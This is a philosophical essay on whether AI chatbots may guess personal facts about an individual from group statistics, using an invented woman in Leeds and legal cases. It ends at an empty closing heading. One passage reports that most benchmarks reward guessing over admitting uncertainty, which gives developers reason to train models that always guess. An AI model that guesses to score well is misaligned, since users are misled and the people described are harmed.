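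Some philosophers think that people should assert only what they know. This rule is called the knowledge norm of assertion, and its best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). It explains why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why "Marta was born in Poland, but I don't know whether she was" sounds wrong even though both halves could be true. It also explains why it is improper to tell somebody flatly that their lottery ticket has lost when the only evidence is the odds. Critics find the rule too strict, because a person who repeats a misprint from a reliable newspaper breaks it without being unreasonable. They propose that good reasons for belief are enough, but then they need another explanation of why the remark about the ticket is improper.

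Thomson's explanation is about what the listener will do. Bert has bought five of the hundred lottery tickets. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose," and advises him to throw the tickets away. If Bert throws them away and one of them wins, he will have to wait six months for the prize. Thomson thinks that Alfred acts wrongly even if Bert loses. By claiming to know, Alfred implies that he has inside information, perhaps that someone has rigged the draw, but he has only the odds, which Bert knew when he bought the tickets.

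A user who asks a chatbot about Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds is in Bert's position. The user already knows her surname and can see that it is Polish. If the chatbot says flatly that she was born in Poland, the user will assume that it has a record of her. Most users could have guessed the same from her surname, so the answer adds only a false impression of its source. This objection holds whether or not a language model can know anything, which philosophers dispute, because a company that offers a chatbot as a source of information invites people to rely on it.

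Thomson adds that the more the listener stands to lose, the surer the speaker must be. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge this morning may say "I know there's some there" to a hungry friend, but should go and look if a mistake would be terrible. (Defenders of moral encroachment go further and hold that moral stakes affect whether the belief itself has enough support.)

These objections mostly don't apply to hedged sentences. Thomson lists "It is highly probable that p is true" among the weaker things a speaker can say, and thinks that such sentences don't invite the listener to take the speaker's word for p. Under the knowledge norm, a speaker who says that Marta was probably born in Poland needs to know only that this is probable. The argument from knowledge therefore applies mostly to unhedged answers, and it gives a model little reason to stay silent if it can hedge and users take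 the hedge seriously.

### Shonubi's seven earlier trips

American judges have had to decide whether statistics about other people can establish a fact about one man. In December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown from Lagos. He passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury convicted him for that trip. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips. He multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to cover all the trips and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months for 3,419.2 grams.

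According to *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the appeals court rejected the multiplication and demanded "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. Weinstein then held an elaborate hearing, where he received data on the heroin that officials had seized from 117 other Nigerian smugglers, all caught at JFK with swallowed balloons during the period of Shonubi's trips. One expert put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons to study the task, and concluded that smugglers improve with practice. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and again sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

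The appeals court reversed him a second time. Newman, writing for the court, accepted that the records of the 117 arguably provided some basis for an estimate, but they showed what other people had done. The court ordered a sentence based only on the last trip, plus an increase for lying at the trial, and Shonubi's term fell to 97 months.

The prosecution had also estimated the load from the last trip. A chemist weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Weinstein asked why this was acceptable if his own estimate was not. Newman replied that Shonubi hadn't objected to the chemist's estimate, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that the four balloons were his own. A defence expert gave a statistical reason, which doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge. The chemist had chosen the four balloons at random from the 103, but the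 117 smugglers were not a random sample from a group that included Shonubi's earlier trips, so they may have differed from him in ways that affected the load.

*Shonubi* supports the philosophers' argument less than it seems to. *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) emphasizes that the statistics were used to decide Shonubi's punishment, not his guilt. Newman ties the rule to an unusual feature of the federal sentencing guidelines, which punished conduct outside the conviction as severely as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it. He also leaves open whether statistics could be used alongside some specific evidence. Weinstein, who imposed the final sentence in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), calls the shorter term just but the reasoning behind it dubious. The federal rules treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters more or less probable, and he found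 no basis in them for a special category of "specific" evidence.

### Which group?

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson used the case to raise a different difficulty in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). Shonubi was a Nigerian who smuggled heroin through JFK, but he also belonged to many other groups, such as smugglers of all nationalities and people who flew by way of Amsterdam. Each group may have a different average, and nothing in the data shows which one is his. The estimates in Newman's opinion also depended heavily on the assumptions behind them:

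| Method | Heroin over eight trips |
|---|---|
| Eight times the load from the last trip | 3,419 g |
| Average load of the 117 others for seven trips, plus his last load | 3,452 g |
| Loads rising evenly from the smallest among the 117 to his last | 1,930 g |
| The same, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's low-end loads, reduced for the chance that a trip carried no heroin | 2,110 g |

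The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, but the sentencing bands were wide, and three of the five totals fall within the range Weinstein chose.

For Marta, the choice of group can reverse the answer. Suppose that the thousand women in Leeds with names like hers divide by age as follows (these figures are invented too):

| Group | Women | Born in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1,000 | 80% |
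| Under 25 | 200 | 35% |
| 25 to 60 | 700 | 95% |
| Over 60 | 100 | 65% |

If the user mentions that Marta is 22, the guess changes from "probably Poland" to "probably not Poland". The usual advice is to use the narrowest group with good statistics, but the narrowest group contains only Marta. The rate in that group is either 0% or 100%, and anyone who knew which would already know the answer.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem arises both when probability is defined as a frequency in a group and under versions of the other main interpretations. Someone who takes probability to be a person's degree of confidence can avoid choosing a group by allowing any consistent degree of confidence. But then 80% is no better an answer about Marta than 10%, and any rule that favours 80% has to specify which of her attributes count.

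The reference class problem has partial remedies. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* borrows from model selection, the branch of statistics that compares rival models of the same data. These methods favour dividing people into finer groups when that improves predictions, but not when it only adds complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone predicts for many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. A developer could therefore check a chatbot's estimates across thousands of people, by age and by city, and correct them where they are wrong. That would make the chatbot more reliable overall, but it wouldn't establish that 80% is the right figure for Marta.

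Enoch and colleagues point out that individual evidence has the same problem. An eyewitness who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 50% of the time at night and 90% of the time about buses. The problem is therefore no special reason to distrust group statistics, but it does affect how a model should hedge. "Marta was probably born in Poland" doesn't show which group the model chose. If the model instead writes "most women in Leeds with that name were born in Poland", a user who knows that Marta is 22 can see that the figure may not fit her.

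### Accuracy without knowledge

Many critics of the distinction reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, a point Schauer also makes about generalizations. Thomson can accept this. How often a witness mistakes green for red affects how confident a court should be that the taxi's colour caused the testimony. But in her view the court is then using statistics to judge whether the testimony is causally linked to this accident, and the share of red taxis in town provides no such link to judge.

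The more serious objection comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves, who think that the law shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. One convicts only on evidence that philosophers would approve of, while the other uses weaker kinds of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge. David Papineau's *The Disvalue of Knowledge* (2021) argues that a concern with knowledge distorts the use of statistical evidence in criminal trials and does harm outside the courts too.

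Enoch and colleagues defend the courts' caution on practical grounds instead. If a court will convict everyone at a stadium because most of the crowd didn't pay, buying a ticket doesn't protect a spectator from conviction, so spectators have less reason to buy one. This argument doesn't apply to Marta's birthplace, which she can't change. It has some force for a criminal record, because if chatbots inferred convictions from names, people would benefit less from staying out of trouble.

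Refusing to act on statistics can also be unjust. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, discusses pharmaceutical and industrial negligence lawsuits in which any of several companies may have caused an injury and no evidence shows which one did. If the court insists on such evidence, the injured person may get nothing, so Ross would sometimes impose liability based on statistics alone. Chatbots rarely face this choice, since a user who doesn't learn where Marta was born usually loses very little.

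The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes Cohen's and Thomson's cases as a continuing key challenge for legal probabilism, which treats standards of proof as thresholds of probability. Brian Hedden and Colyvan gave the theory a qualified defence in 2019. A probabilist can explain some of the unease about the rodeo by saying that the lack of evidence about A is suspicious, because organisers with a good claim could normally produce some. This explanation works less well for the lottery. If a probability of 95% were enough for a flat assertion, a chatbot could tell every ticket holder in a large lottery that they had lost, and it would certainly be wrong about the winner. A probabilist has to accept this result or explain why assertion needs more than a high probability.

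Defenders of silence have the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot's recollections from documents are right 70% of the time and its guesses from names are right 95% of the time. Even if only the recollections are sensitive, a user who wants as few false statements as possible should prefer the guesses, and it isn't obvious what that user would gain from sensitive evidence.

The objection to guessing also applies when the guess would favour Marta. In the invented figures, 98% of the women in her group have no conviction, but that base rate doesn't entitle the model to tell a landlord that she has no criminal record. A bare "I don't know" might make the landlord suspicious. The model can avoid both the unsupported claim and the suspicion by replying that it has no information about her and that few women in her group have a conviction.

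## The case that some accurate guesses wrong the person

Some philosophers hold that guessing about someone from their group can wrong that person even if the odds are accurate, and sometimes even if the guess is true. Wronging someone, in this sense, means giving them a justified complaint, whether or not they end up worse off. Saying "probably" may not answer this objection, though it greatly weakens the objections from knowledge.

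### The coat check at the Cosmos Club

In the best-known example, a woman at the Cosmos Club took John Hope Franklin, the club's first black member, for an attendant and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin recalls in the memoir that Gendler quotes that he patiently told her to try a uniformed attendant.

Gendler bets that most of her own readers made a similar guess, concluding that Franklin was black before she said so. She introduces him as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom* and withholds his race at first, even cutting the word "white" from his description of the woman. Like the woman, these readers relied on group associations, but they were right, and it is hard to see how they insulted him. Yet their guess may have had weaker statistical support than the woman's. Gendler checked the seven authors on one list of the best books about the history of slavery and, as far as she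 could tell, none was of African descent.

The odds therefore don't explain why only one of these guesses was insulting. A better explanation is that the woman's guess treated Franklin as a servant at his own party, in a country that had long confined black people to such roles.

But she overlooked his suit, so she may simply have been careless. To tell whether a careful guess can wrong someone, we need a case without such a clue. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a dinner after a philosophy conference. A guest whose skin colour is common among the waiters and rare among the philosophers comes back from the restroom, and another diner, Jim, takes the guest for a waiter and asks where his water is. Jim could say afterwards that he felt no ill will and believed what his evidence supported. Basu thinks this apology is inadequate, because Jim wronged the guest by what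 he believed as well as by what he said.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Most people would accept that Jim's remark was hurtful. Basu uses a series of cases to argue for the much more controversial claim that his belief was a separate wrong.

Mark, who has a drinking problem, has been sober for eight months. At a reception somebody spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his partner, Maria, smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology for the belief, although the evidence favoured it. A sceptic could reply that Mark is hurt only because the belief is false and he can tell from Maria's face that she holds it. So Basu imagines a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has in fact just cooked a curry, and he will never hear of the hermit. Basu thinks the hermit wrongs Sanjeev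 anyway, just as a partner's affair would wrong someone who never found out about it.

Unlike the hermit, Sherlock Holmes has good evidence for his guesses. In a 1985 film, the young Holmes sees a name tag that reads "J Watson" and guesses "James" because he thinks it is the most common name with that initial. The name is John, his second choice. His other guesses are right, including that Watson comes from the north of England, has a doctor for a father and likes custard tarts. Watson tells him there is no need to be rude. Basu argues that Holmes looks at people as objects to study, predict and manage, and that people feel wronged by this even when he only works out what they had for breakfast.

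Guessing "James" from an initial is much like guessing "Poland" from a surname, so Basu's diagnosis could count against almost any guess about Marta Kowalczyk. But Holmes also announces his conclusions, and he bases the one about tarts partly on Watson's figure. A doctor who infers from a patient's stained fingers that he smokes, and keeps quiet about it, doesn't seem to wrong him. The Holmes case is better evidence that telling people what you have deduced about them can be disrespectful.

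*There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* rejects Basu's claim outright ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). It separates the belief itself from related things that might wrong someone, such as a partner's decision to end the relationship because of the supposed drinking. Someone who takes this view can still call the hermit a racist, but can't say that he has wronged Sanjeev.

*How can beliefs wrong* (2020) sets out two connected problems about how morality could forbid a belief. First, if Jim has a moral duty not to believe that the guest is a waiter, that duty has no bearing on whether the guest is one, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason against the belief, as a bribe would be. Second, if morality forbids only beliefs that the evidence fails to support, it is redundant, because ordinary standards of evidence already forbid them.

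### How stakes could raise the evidence needed

Moral encroachment is the view that the moral stakes of a belief help determine how much evidence is enough for it, though they are not themselves evidence. This extends Thomson's point about the chicken in the fridge from what a speaker may claim to what someone may believe, and from the listener to the person the belief is about.

Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives the example of someone who concludes that a man, Jones, is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors. Accepting that conclusion means no longer planning for the possibility that it is false. This saves effort, but if the conclusion is false, Jones may be harmed. Bolinger therefore argues that accepting it is justified only if the evidence makes it safe enough to ignore the alternative, given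 the consequences of a mistake.

Suppose 95 of every 100 black men in the lobby of the Cosmos Club are attendants (an invented figure). A guest who hands her coat check to any black man there saves a few seconds 95 times in 100 and humiliates a member the other five. If a humiliation is more than 19 times as bad as losing those few seconds, she shouldn't assume any black man there is an attendant. If 99 of every 100 were attendants, a humiliation would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

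Bolinger adds that these errors aren't spread evenly. If twenty guests a year reason this way about one black member, all twenty hand him their coat checks, while a white member probably gets none. Each guest's guess was 95% likely to be right, but the member can complain about the whole series because the generalization exposes him to the same mistake repeatedly.

A chatbot may concentrate the errors even more. If it answers "Poland" for all thousand women in Marta's group, it will be wrong about the same 200 women every time someone asks. People guessing for themselves would sometimes disagree, but many landlords consulting the same model could all make the same mistake about the same woman from Bradford.

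Sarah Moss gives a different explanation in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). Knowing something requires ruling out the alternatives that deserve consideration. Moss argues that when we form beliefs about a person, we often have a moral duty to consider that they might be an exception to a statistical generalization. A base rate below 100% can't rule that out, because it implies some exceptions. Moving from 80% to 99% therefore doesn't help on Moss's account, since Marta could still be one of the ten in a thousand who are exceptions, whereas on Bolinger's a high enough share could outweigh the harm of a mistake.

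Moss also applies moral encroachment to degrees of confidence. Suppose a visitor to a firm where most of the female employees are administrative assistants sees a woman and thinks, "She is probably an administrative assistant." For Moss, even this hedged thought can lack adequate support. So "Marta was probably born in Poland" may also lack adequate support.

High stakes can also favour a guess. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalizations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. The same problem could arise when a hospital guesses a patient's language. If Marta were in danger there, it would be strange for the danger to make her surname better evidence that she understood Polish. A defender of encroachment can say that the staff should call an interpreter without forming a belief about her. That seems sensible, but a critic can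 reply that Jim's case is also about what he did rather than what he believed.

### Accurate figures and bad inferences

Georgi Gardiner, one of the main critics of moral encroachment, defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. Gardiner holds that immoral beliefs about people also fail ordinary standards of reasoning. The woman at the Cosmos Club fits this view easily, because she gave too much weight to skin colour and too little to a suit. If immoral beliefs generally go wrong in this way, there is no need to demand more evidence for a belief on moral grounds.

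Gardiner also argues that we can't judge such a belief apart from the understanding that surrounds it. Two visitors to the firm may both think a woman is probably an assistant. One knows the firm rarely promotes women and would drop the guess at the first contrary sign. The other takes the figure to show what work suits women. They believe the same thing, and it is equally likely to be true, but the second visitor has misunderstood the firm.

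Defenders of encroachment can cite Jim's case, because Basu stipulates that Jim had good evidence. Someone who holds Gardiner's view can reply that Jim's reasoning was not at fault, and that the episode reflects an unjust society and a philosophy profession in which few people look like the guest. This seems plausible about what Jim thought, but it is a poor defence of what he said, because he could have looked for a waiter he recognised before complaining about his water.

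Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, identifies another flaw in reasoning, one that doesn't depend on moral stakes. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning how far someone can extend it to cases beyond those it came from. A statistic that is correct for one population can mislead when applied to another. The flaw affects harmless generalizations as well as those about race or sex, but in demographic generalizations it can lead people to treat the result of particular social conditions as a fixed fact about a group.

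Unrepresentative training text is a serious problem for language models. Suppose that nearly all the women called Kowalczyk in a model's training text are Polish athletes and academics. The generalization that women called Kowalczyk were born in Poland could then be accurate for the women in the text but wrong for many of those in Leeds, few of whom anyone writes about. The problem is worse for crime, because news reports name people when they are convicted and seldom mention that someone has no record. A model that applied the pattern in those reports to everyone with a similar name would greatly overestimate how many of them are criminals. Gardiner and Munton would both count these as faults that a developer could correct with better data. Basu, Moss and Bolinger hold that a person can still have a complaint after the figures are corrected.

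### The demand to be treated as an individual

People who object to profiling often say simply that people should be judged as individuals. The fourth chapter of Erin Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025) opens with a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an early American gay rights activist, at a 1960s rally, where she holds a sign making this demand on behalf of homosexuals. The demand is appealing but hard to define. If it prohibited every inference from a group to a member, a patient would wrong a surgeon by expecting her to know anatomy.

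In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) allows generalizing about people but sets two conditions, both based on respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. Someone who judges Marta must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used that capacity, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available. If the judgement is about her choices, it also mustn't belittle her ability to make them for herself. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he describes the requirement as taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal.

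A landlord fails the first condition by rejecting Marta because of a statistic about Polish tenants, despite seeing that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. A landlord fails the second by assuming that she'll break the law because "people like her" do, which treats her future conduct as already determined by her group.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects, much as Schauer does, that individual evidence is also statistical, which would include Marta's rent record. In his view, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including group statistics.

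This objection defeats the popular version of the demand but does little to weaken Eidelson's, because Eidelson never claimed that the two kinds of evidence differ in logical form. Marta's rent record matters because it concerns what she did, whereas her surname reflects what her parents were called or whom she married. Eidelson needs to show only that this difference deserves respect, but on that view someone can respect Marta as an individual and still guess a great deal about her.

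Beeghly argues that a theory of wrongful stereotyping can't be based on failure to treat people as individuals. According to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), Beeghly's book presents the wrongs of stereotyping as many and diverse. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, Beeghly draws on *This Bridge Called My Back*, a 1981 anthology by women of colour, and concludes that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm. This account explains more cases than a single principle could, including the insult to Franklin and the loss of a flat. It is less helpful for deciding in advance whether to guess, because a chatbot with no information about Marta often has none about what the user will do with the answer.

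### When there is no individual evidence

A model with no record of Marta has no evidence of her choices to neglect, so Eidelson's first condition seems to permit a guess from her name. Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal goes further. If her name and city are the only information available, treating her as an individual means using them, and a model that refused would be ignoring relevant information.

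Both accounts refer to evidence that is *reasonably available*, which includes whatever a chatbot could find by asking or searching. Despite these results, then, both accounts require the chatbot to look before guessing. How much looking is reasonable should depend on the question. A single search might be enough before choosing how to pronounce her surname, but far too little before telling a landlord whether she pays her bills.

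The demand also affects how the model uses the information it finds. Suppose the search finds one page, where Marta says she moved her family to Leeds to start a bakery. That is evidence of a choice she made, and a model that still described her as a typical Polish care worker would fail Eidelson's first condition. Under Phelps's formula, the model would move its estimate towards the group average because it has so little information about her. That may be reasonable for a guess about her income, but it would be a poor way to describe the life she has chosen.

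If a model can't find out about the person, it can still decline to guess. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues that the moral failure in demographic profiling is the decision not to suspend judgement, so it doesn't need to claim that beliefs themselves are immoral or that stakes change the evidence. On this view, the main moral reason to suspend judgement is to promote social equality, which also explains why flattering guesses about a group can be objectionable. Accounts based on the harm mistakes cause have trouble explaining this. The argument suits chatbots particularly well because, unlike Phelps's employer, they can decline to decide.

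### Can a model wrong someone by believing?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. If they don't, Basu's argument can't apply to them directly. A model may assign a high probability to "Poland" while processing Marta's name and then answer "I don't know". Its internal state would correspond to the belief the hermit keeps to himself.

It is hard to see how that state alone wrongs Marta. Basu's hermit fails to relate to Sanjeev as one person should relate to another, which presupposes that the hermit could have. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can enter or refuse such a relationship. Even if models have beliefs of some kind, it wouldn't follow that they owe people anything in forming them.

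The complaint about words and actions still applies. A chatbot that tells a landlord that Marta is probably foreign has affected how he sees her, whatever went on inside the model. If it writes her a letter for him and greets her in Polish without being asked to, she may feel, like the guest at dinner, that someone has decided she doesn't belong. In both cases she can complain to the developer, who chose how readily the model guesses, and to the landlord, who chose to rely on the guess. The user can also form a belief of the kind that worries Basu, even if the model can't.

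This makes the moral question about the developer's policy rather than the model's inner states. A person in conversation makes one guess at a time, but a developer decides in advance how a chatbot will answer about thousands of women. The developer can predict that the chatbot will wrongly say that 200 of every thousand women were born in Poland, and so can't use Jim's excuse that he made an honest mistake about one person.

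### Two rulings against group statistics

Some courts and tribunals have rejected similar policies without asking what anyone believed. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Its mortality tables showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so the average woman's pension would cost more. It therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary for the same monthly pension.

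In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but still held that the surcharge on women's pension contributions was unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits an employer from discriminating against any *individual* because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid extra for pension years they would never receive. The department objected that without the surcharge men would subsidise women. The court replied that in insurance better risks always subsidise poorer ones, as healthy workers do for sick ones. It also noted that heavier smoking among men might explain a good part of the gap, which is close to Munton's worry about treating a social fact as permanent.

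The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) extended the rule in *Arizona v. Norris* to plans that took equal contributions but paid women less per month.

*Manhart* required equal contributions from men and women, which in effect meant setting them by the average for all employees. The court thus replaced a narrow reference class with a wider one. It didn't require the department to find out how long each woman would live, which would have been impossible. Using the wider class works for pensions because everyone has to pay something. For Marta's birthplace, it would mean using figures for the whole of Leeds and answering "probably Britain", a worse guess that is no more specific to her. For a chatbot, the closer equivalent of equal treatment is to give no answer based on her name.

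In the Finnish credit case, individual evidence was easy to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. He had no record of missed payments, and the company didn't ask about his income. It relied on a score based on how common bad credit was among people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company would have given him credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

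The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice in decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018 in the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The tribunal agreed that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but took this to mean checking the applicant's own income, assets and payment history, not applying to him a model of how other people behave. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination and adds that the company had six months to change its policy or pay €100,000. The company didn't appeal.

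The decision is a less clear-cut rejection of sound statistics than *Manhart*. The tribunal found that the company hadn't shown that where someone lives reveals anything about that person's ability to repay. It also left room for age to count in some assessments of young applicants. The company could still calculate a group score, as long as it didn't decide on that basis alone. This is roughly Eidelson's first condition, backed by a fine. Kirsi Pimiä, the ombudsman who brought the case, said in a statement published by Equinet that anybody can face such discrimination, as this young man who spoke the majority language had.

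Both rulings concern decisions about pay or credit, and neither prohibits merely stating a statistic. They would be most relevant to Marta if an employer or a lender used a chatbot's guess to decide how to treat her.

### Which guesses about Marta would be ruled out

The accounts disagree most about harmless facts and least about crime. The table assumes that the model has searched and found nothing, has accurate figures for women in Leeds, and hedges its guess.

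| Account | Ethnicity | Criminal record | Health | Country of birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs can wrong | Usually ruled out | Ruled out | Usually ruled out | Doubtful |
| Moral encroachment | Depends on the use | Ruled out | Depends on the use | Usually allowed |
| Projectability | Allowed if the figures fit her | Rarely allowed | Allowed if the figures fit her | Allowed if the figures fit her |
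| Treatment as an individual | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed, except for illnesses blamed on her choices | Allowed |

Guessing a person's country of birth is "doubtful" on Basu's account because she objects to studying people as specimens, even when the guesses are as trivial as Holmes's. A hospital looking for an interpreter isn't studying Marta that way, so Basu could accept the same guess there. Moral encroachment would usually allow the guess too, but not when it is made by a landlord who wants a British tenant. Guessing ethnicity is riskier than guessing birthplace, even though a surname is better evidence of ethnicity, because people have used ethnicity to exclude others far more often than they have used birthplace.

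The accounts disagree about guesses concerning health because such guesses can help or harm. If a doctor asks which inherited conditions are more common among people of Polish descent, not answering could do more harm than a wrong guess. If an employer asks whether Marta is likely to take sick leave, she bears the consequences of any error. Eidelson's conditions hardly apply to inherited illness, which nobody chooses, but they would count against inferring that Marta drinks.

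Basu describes a case that closely resembles guessing whether someone has a criminal record. Jake, a security guard, sees a customer, Jada, leave a shop and believes she stole her purse. He does nothing because he despises his employer, but Basu thinks he still wrongs Jada. A chatbot's guess, by contrast, would normally reach someone who might act on it.

A flat "yes" to the landlord's question about convictions would nearly always be wrong, so we can reject it without a theory of moral encroachment. A true, hedged answer is harder to reject. Suppose that 2% of the women in Marta's group have a conviction, as before, and 1% of other women in Leeds do. The model could tell the landlord that women like Marta are twice as likely as other women in Leeds to have a conviction. That answer would be accurate without implying any knowledge of Marta herself, but she could still lose the flat because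 of what 20 other women did.

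## The case for answering only above a threshold

On the fourth position, the model should guess when the chance of being right outweighs the harm of being wrong, and it should word its answer so that the user can see how likely the guess is to be right. The same calculation covers guesses about Marta Kowalczyk that help someone, such as how to pronounce her surname, and guesses that could lose her a flat. Phelps's formula gives the chance of being right, such as 80% for the guess that she was born in Poland, but it doesn't measure the harm of being wrong.

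### Deriving the rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty, which measures the cost of a wrong answer in units of the benefit of a right one. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is more than zero, which happens when

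p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3, and 0.9 when L is 9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

When L is 0, the threshold is also 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Most tests of language models work like this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train a model that always guesses.

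The table shows the average score for four flat answers about Marta, using the invented figures for women in Leeds with names like hers.

| Answer | Chance of being right | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Poland | 80% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| She is a librarian | 4% | −0.92 | −2.84 | −8.60 |
| She has a conviction | 2% | −0.96 | −2.92 | −8.80 |
| She has no conviction | 98% | +0.96 | +0.92 | +0.80 |

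The answer "Poland" passes the threshold at L = 3 but not at L = 9. Over the thousand women, it earns 800 points and loses 600 at L = 3 or 1,800 at L = 9. Gains and losses are equal at L = 4, because there are four right answers for every wrong one. The same rule applies to the calculation about coat checks at the Cosmos Club. A claim that Marta has a conviction fails at all three penalties.

The last row is a bigger problem for the rule. Even at L = 9, the rule lets the model tell a landlord that Marta has no conviction, although the model has no record of her. It would allow this for any L below 49. A false "yes" loses Marta a flat and a false "no" misleads the landlord, so there's no reason to give the two mistakes the same penalty. L has to depend on the answer as well as the question.

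The rule's result also depends on which group the model uses. If the user mentions that Marta is 40, the invented figure for her age group is 95%, so the answer "Poland" passes the threshold even at L = 9. If the user says she is 22, the figure is 35%, and the same answer fails at L = 1.

### Who chooses L?

People who ask chatbots questions rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the right penalty for a wrong answer varies a great deal, because making up what an acronym stands for is less serious than making up an elevator's capacity limit. In a talk on their work, Santosh Vempala said that the score for a wrong answer could be "as negative as you want", with a threshold that changes with the context. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, so any penalty L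 above zero is consistent with them.

So developers end up choosing L, usually without stating a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, answers if its confidence is above about 39%. That corresponds to an L of roughly 0.6, as if a wrong answer did less harm than a right one did good.

Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. Even when the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, the Gemini models about 6%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never. Some models may know more about the Arctic than others, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between the two ChatGPT models,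 which come from the same company.

If the choice is left to the user, it may not account for the harm a wrong answer does to the person it describes. Suppose a landlord gains 1 point from a right answer about Marta's birthplace and loses only 1 from a wrong one, since he can ask her at the viewing. For him L is 1, and an 80% chance of being right is more than enough for the model to answer. But if Marta was born in Bradford and loses the flat because of the answer, she might lose 8 points on the same scale. With both losses counted, L is 9, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

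Marta isn't there to ask for a higher penalty, so one sensible arrangement would be to set a minimum L that includes her loss and let users raise L but not lower it below that minimum.

### Different penalties for different facts

The penalty L should clearly vary with the attribute, since falsely reporting a conviction does far more harm than mispronouncing a surname. Ideally it would also vary with the user's purpose. A chatbot can usually identify the attribute from the question, but often not the purpose. Penalties based only on attributes are therefore cruder than they should be, but a developer could apply them.

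At least one test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), already contains many questions to which the correct answer is "I don't know". In an example that Kalai and colleagues quote, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. A model that guesses from religion gets no credit, however good its statistics are. In effect, BBQ sets the threshold for such guesses at certainty. Stanford's HELM project includes BBQ on its safety leaderboard, but four of the five tests on its main capabilities leaderboard give virtually no credit for "I don't know".

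The scoring scheme also takes for granted that a right answer does good. If the landlord wants a British tenant, a correct "Poland" costs Marta the flat just as surely as a false one. We can add a harm, h, that follows from any answer, whether it is right or wrong. The model should then answer only if

p > (L + h) / (1 + L)

With L at 3 and h at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and "Poland" no longer meets it. If h is 1 or more, no probability is high enough to justify an answer. A defender of thresholds can therefore conclude that the model should not answer without deciding whether odds amount to knowledge, as long as the calculation includes the harm to Marta.

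### Do models follow a stated penalty?

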